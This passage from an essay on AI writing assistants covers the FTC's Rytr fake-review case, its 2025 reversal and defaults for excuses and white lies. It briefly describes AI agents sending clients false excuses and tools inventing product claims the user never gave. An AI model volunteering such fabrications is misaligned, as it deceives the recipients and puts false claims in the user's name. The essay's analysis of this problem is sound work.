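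OpenAI also describes a separate check before dots act. Whether it would help depends on what it looks for. If it only confirms that a dot has permission to email the client, the dot could still send a false excuse.

### The Rytr order

American regulators have already dealt with software that adds details its user never supplied. In September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, accused Rytr of giving people the means to write fake reviews. Rytr sold a writing service with more than 40 uses, including one labelled "Testimonial & Review".

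The FTC's *Complaint* describes a session in which a user typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo". The service returned a review in which a delighted owner said her dog was shedding less and had a shinier coat. Someone who had bought the shampoo and liked it would have needed to delete those claims to post an honest review. She would have been in the same position as the manager, except that she had asked for a draft.

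The heaviest users were clearly not ordinary people recommending a product. Twenty-four subscribers generated more than 10,000 reviews each. Another subscriber generated over 39,200 in a month for "replica" designer handbags and watches, or more than 1,200 a day. The FTC counted reviews generated, not reviews posted, so these figures supply only part of the estimate above.

Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the FTC approved a final order that banned it from offering a review-writing service. The FTC explained in a letter to a member of the public that the ban covered services dedicated to writing reviews or promoted for that purpose. Rytr could still have sold a general assistant that could write a review if someone asked.

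The order lasted about a year. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported on 22 December that the FTC had voted 2–0 to set it aside. The chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented from the original decision, cast one of the two votes. The commissioners were carrying out a White House plan to remove burdens on AI companies, but they also gave legal reasons.

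American law can hold a company responsible for giving others the means to deceive. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations where this applies: the company supplies deceptive marketing material, sells an inherently deceptive product, or knows or has reason to know that a customer will use its product to break the law. The commissioners found none of these in Rytr's case. The original complaint had not alleged that anyone posted a false review, and the commissioners thought producing an editable first draft was a legitimate use.

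They were right about the missing evidence. Their claim that the complaint acknowledged honest uses is less convincing, since the only point in the paragraph they cite is that Rytr produced genuine-sounding reviews quickly and with little effort. They also repeated Ferguson's argument that the case against Rytr would apply equally to makers of pencils and typewriters. That comparison suits an empty text box much better than a tool that fills in the facts, because a customer writing with a pencil has to come up with details like her dog's shinier coat herself.

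The commissioners' reasoning would probably protect the maker of a general email assistant, which has many honest uses. But it also gives companies a reason to avoid running the randomised trial. A company that learned from the trial that its assistant's drafts were producing false business claims might become liable because it knew, while a company that never ran one could say it didn't know. Regulators who want such trials could promise not to use the results against companies that act on them.

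### White lies and cover stories

Many people would object to an assistant that refused to help with any falsehood. Someone may say she has other plans to avoid hurting a friend, or tell her manager she was in a meeting when she was at a clinic. A woman hiding from a violent former partner may need to lie about where she lives. A novelist needs to write characters who lie, which deceives nobody.

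None of these cases requires the assistant to volunteer a lie. Under a rule about unrequested drafts, each of these people can still ask for what she needs. The rule should affect the novelist least, as long as the assistant can tell a story from an email, and if it can't, it should ask her which one she is writing.

Privacy and safety limit what a truthful default should contain. An assistant that has read the calendar could write "Sorry, I was at the clinic", which would be accurate but much worse than an invented meeting. For the woman in hiding, a true detail about her location could be dangerous. The default should therefore leave out reasons, true or false, unless the user adds one. Keeping a reason private is not deception in itself, because the manager can refuse to explain a delay without trying to make her client believe anything false.

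The charge of paternalism is harder to dismiss. Adults are entitled to decide what they tell their friends and clients, and a company that withholds a convenient excuse makes a moral choice for them. But the company already has to choose which few of the model's many possible drafts to show. If it leaves out false excuses, a user who wants one can still type it in a few seconds, whereas suggesting them puts them in front of people who weren't looking for them.

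The drawback is greater for someone writing in a second language, who may depend on suggestions to sound polite. In some settings an apology without a reason sounds cold, and a friend who gets a bare "I can't come" may be hurt. An assistant could meet most of that need by asking whether the writer wants to give a reason, then helping her phrase whatever reason she gives. People would still sometimes fail to think of a kind lie in time to tell it.
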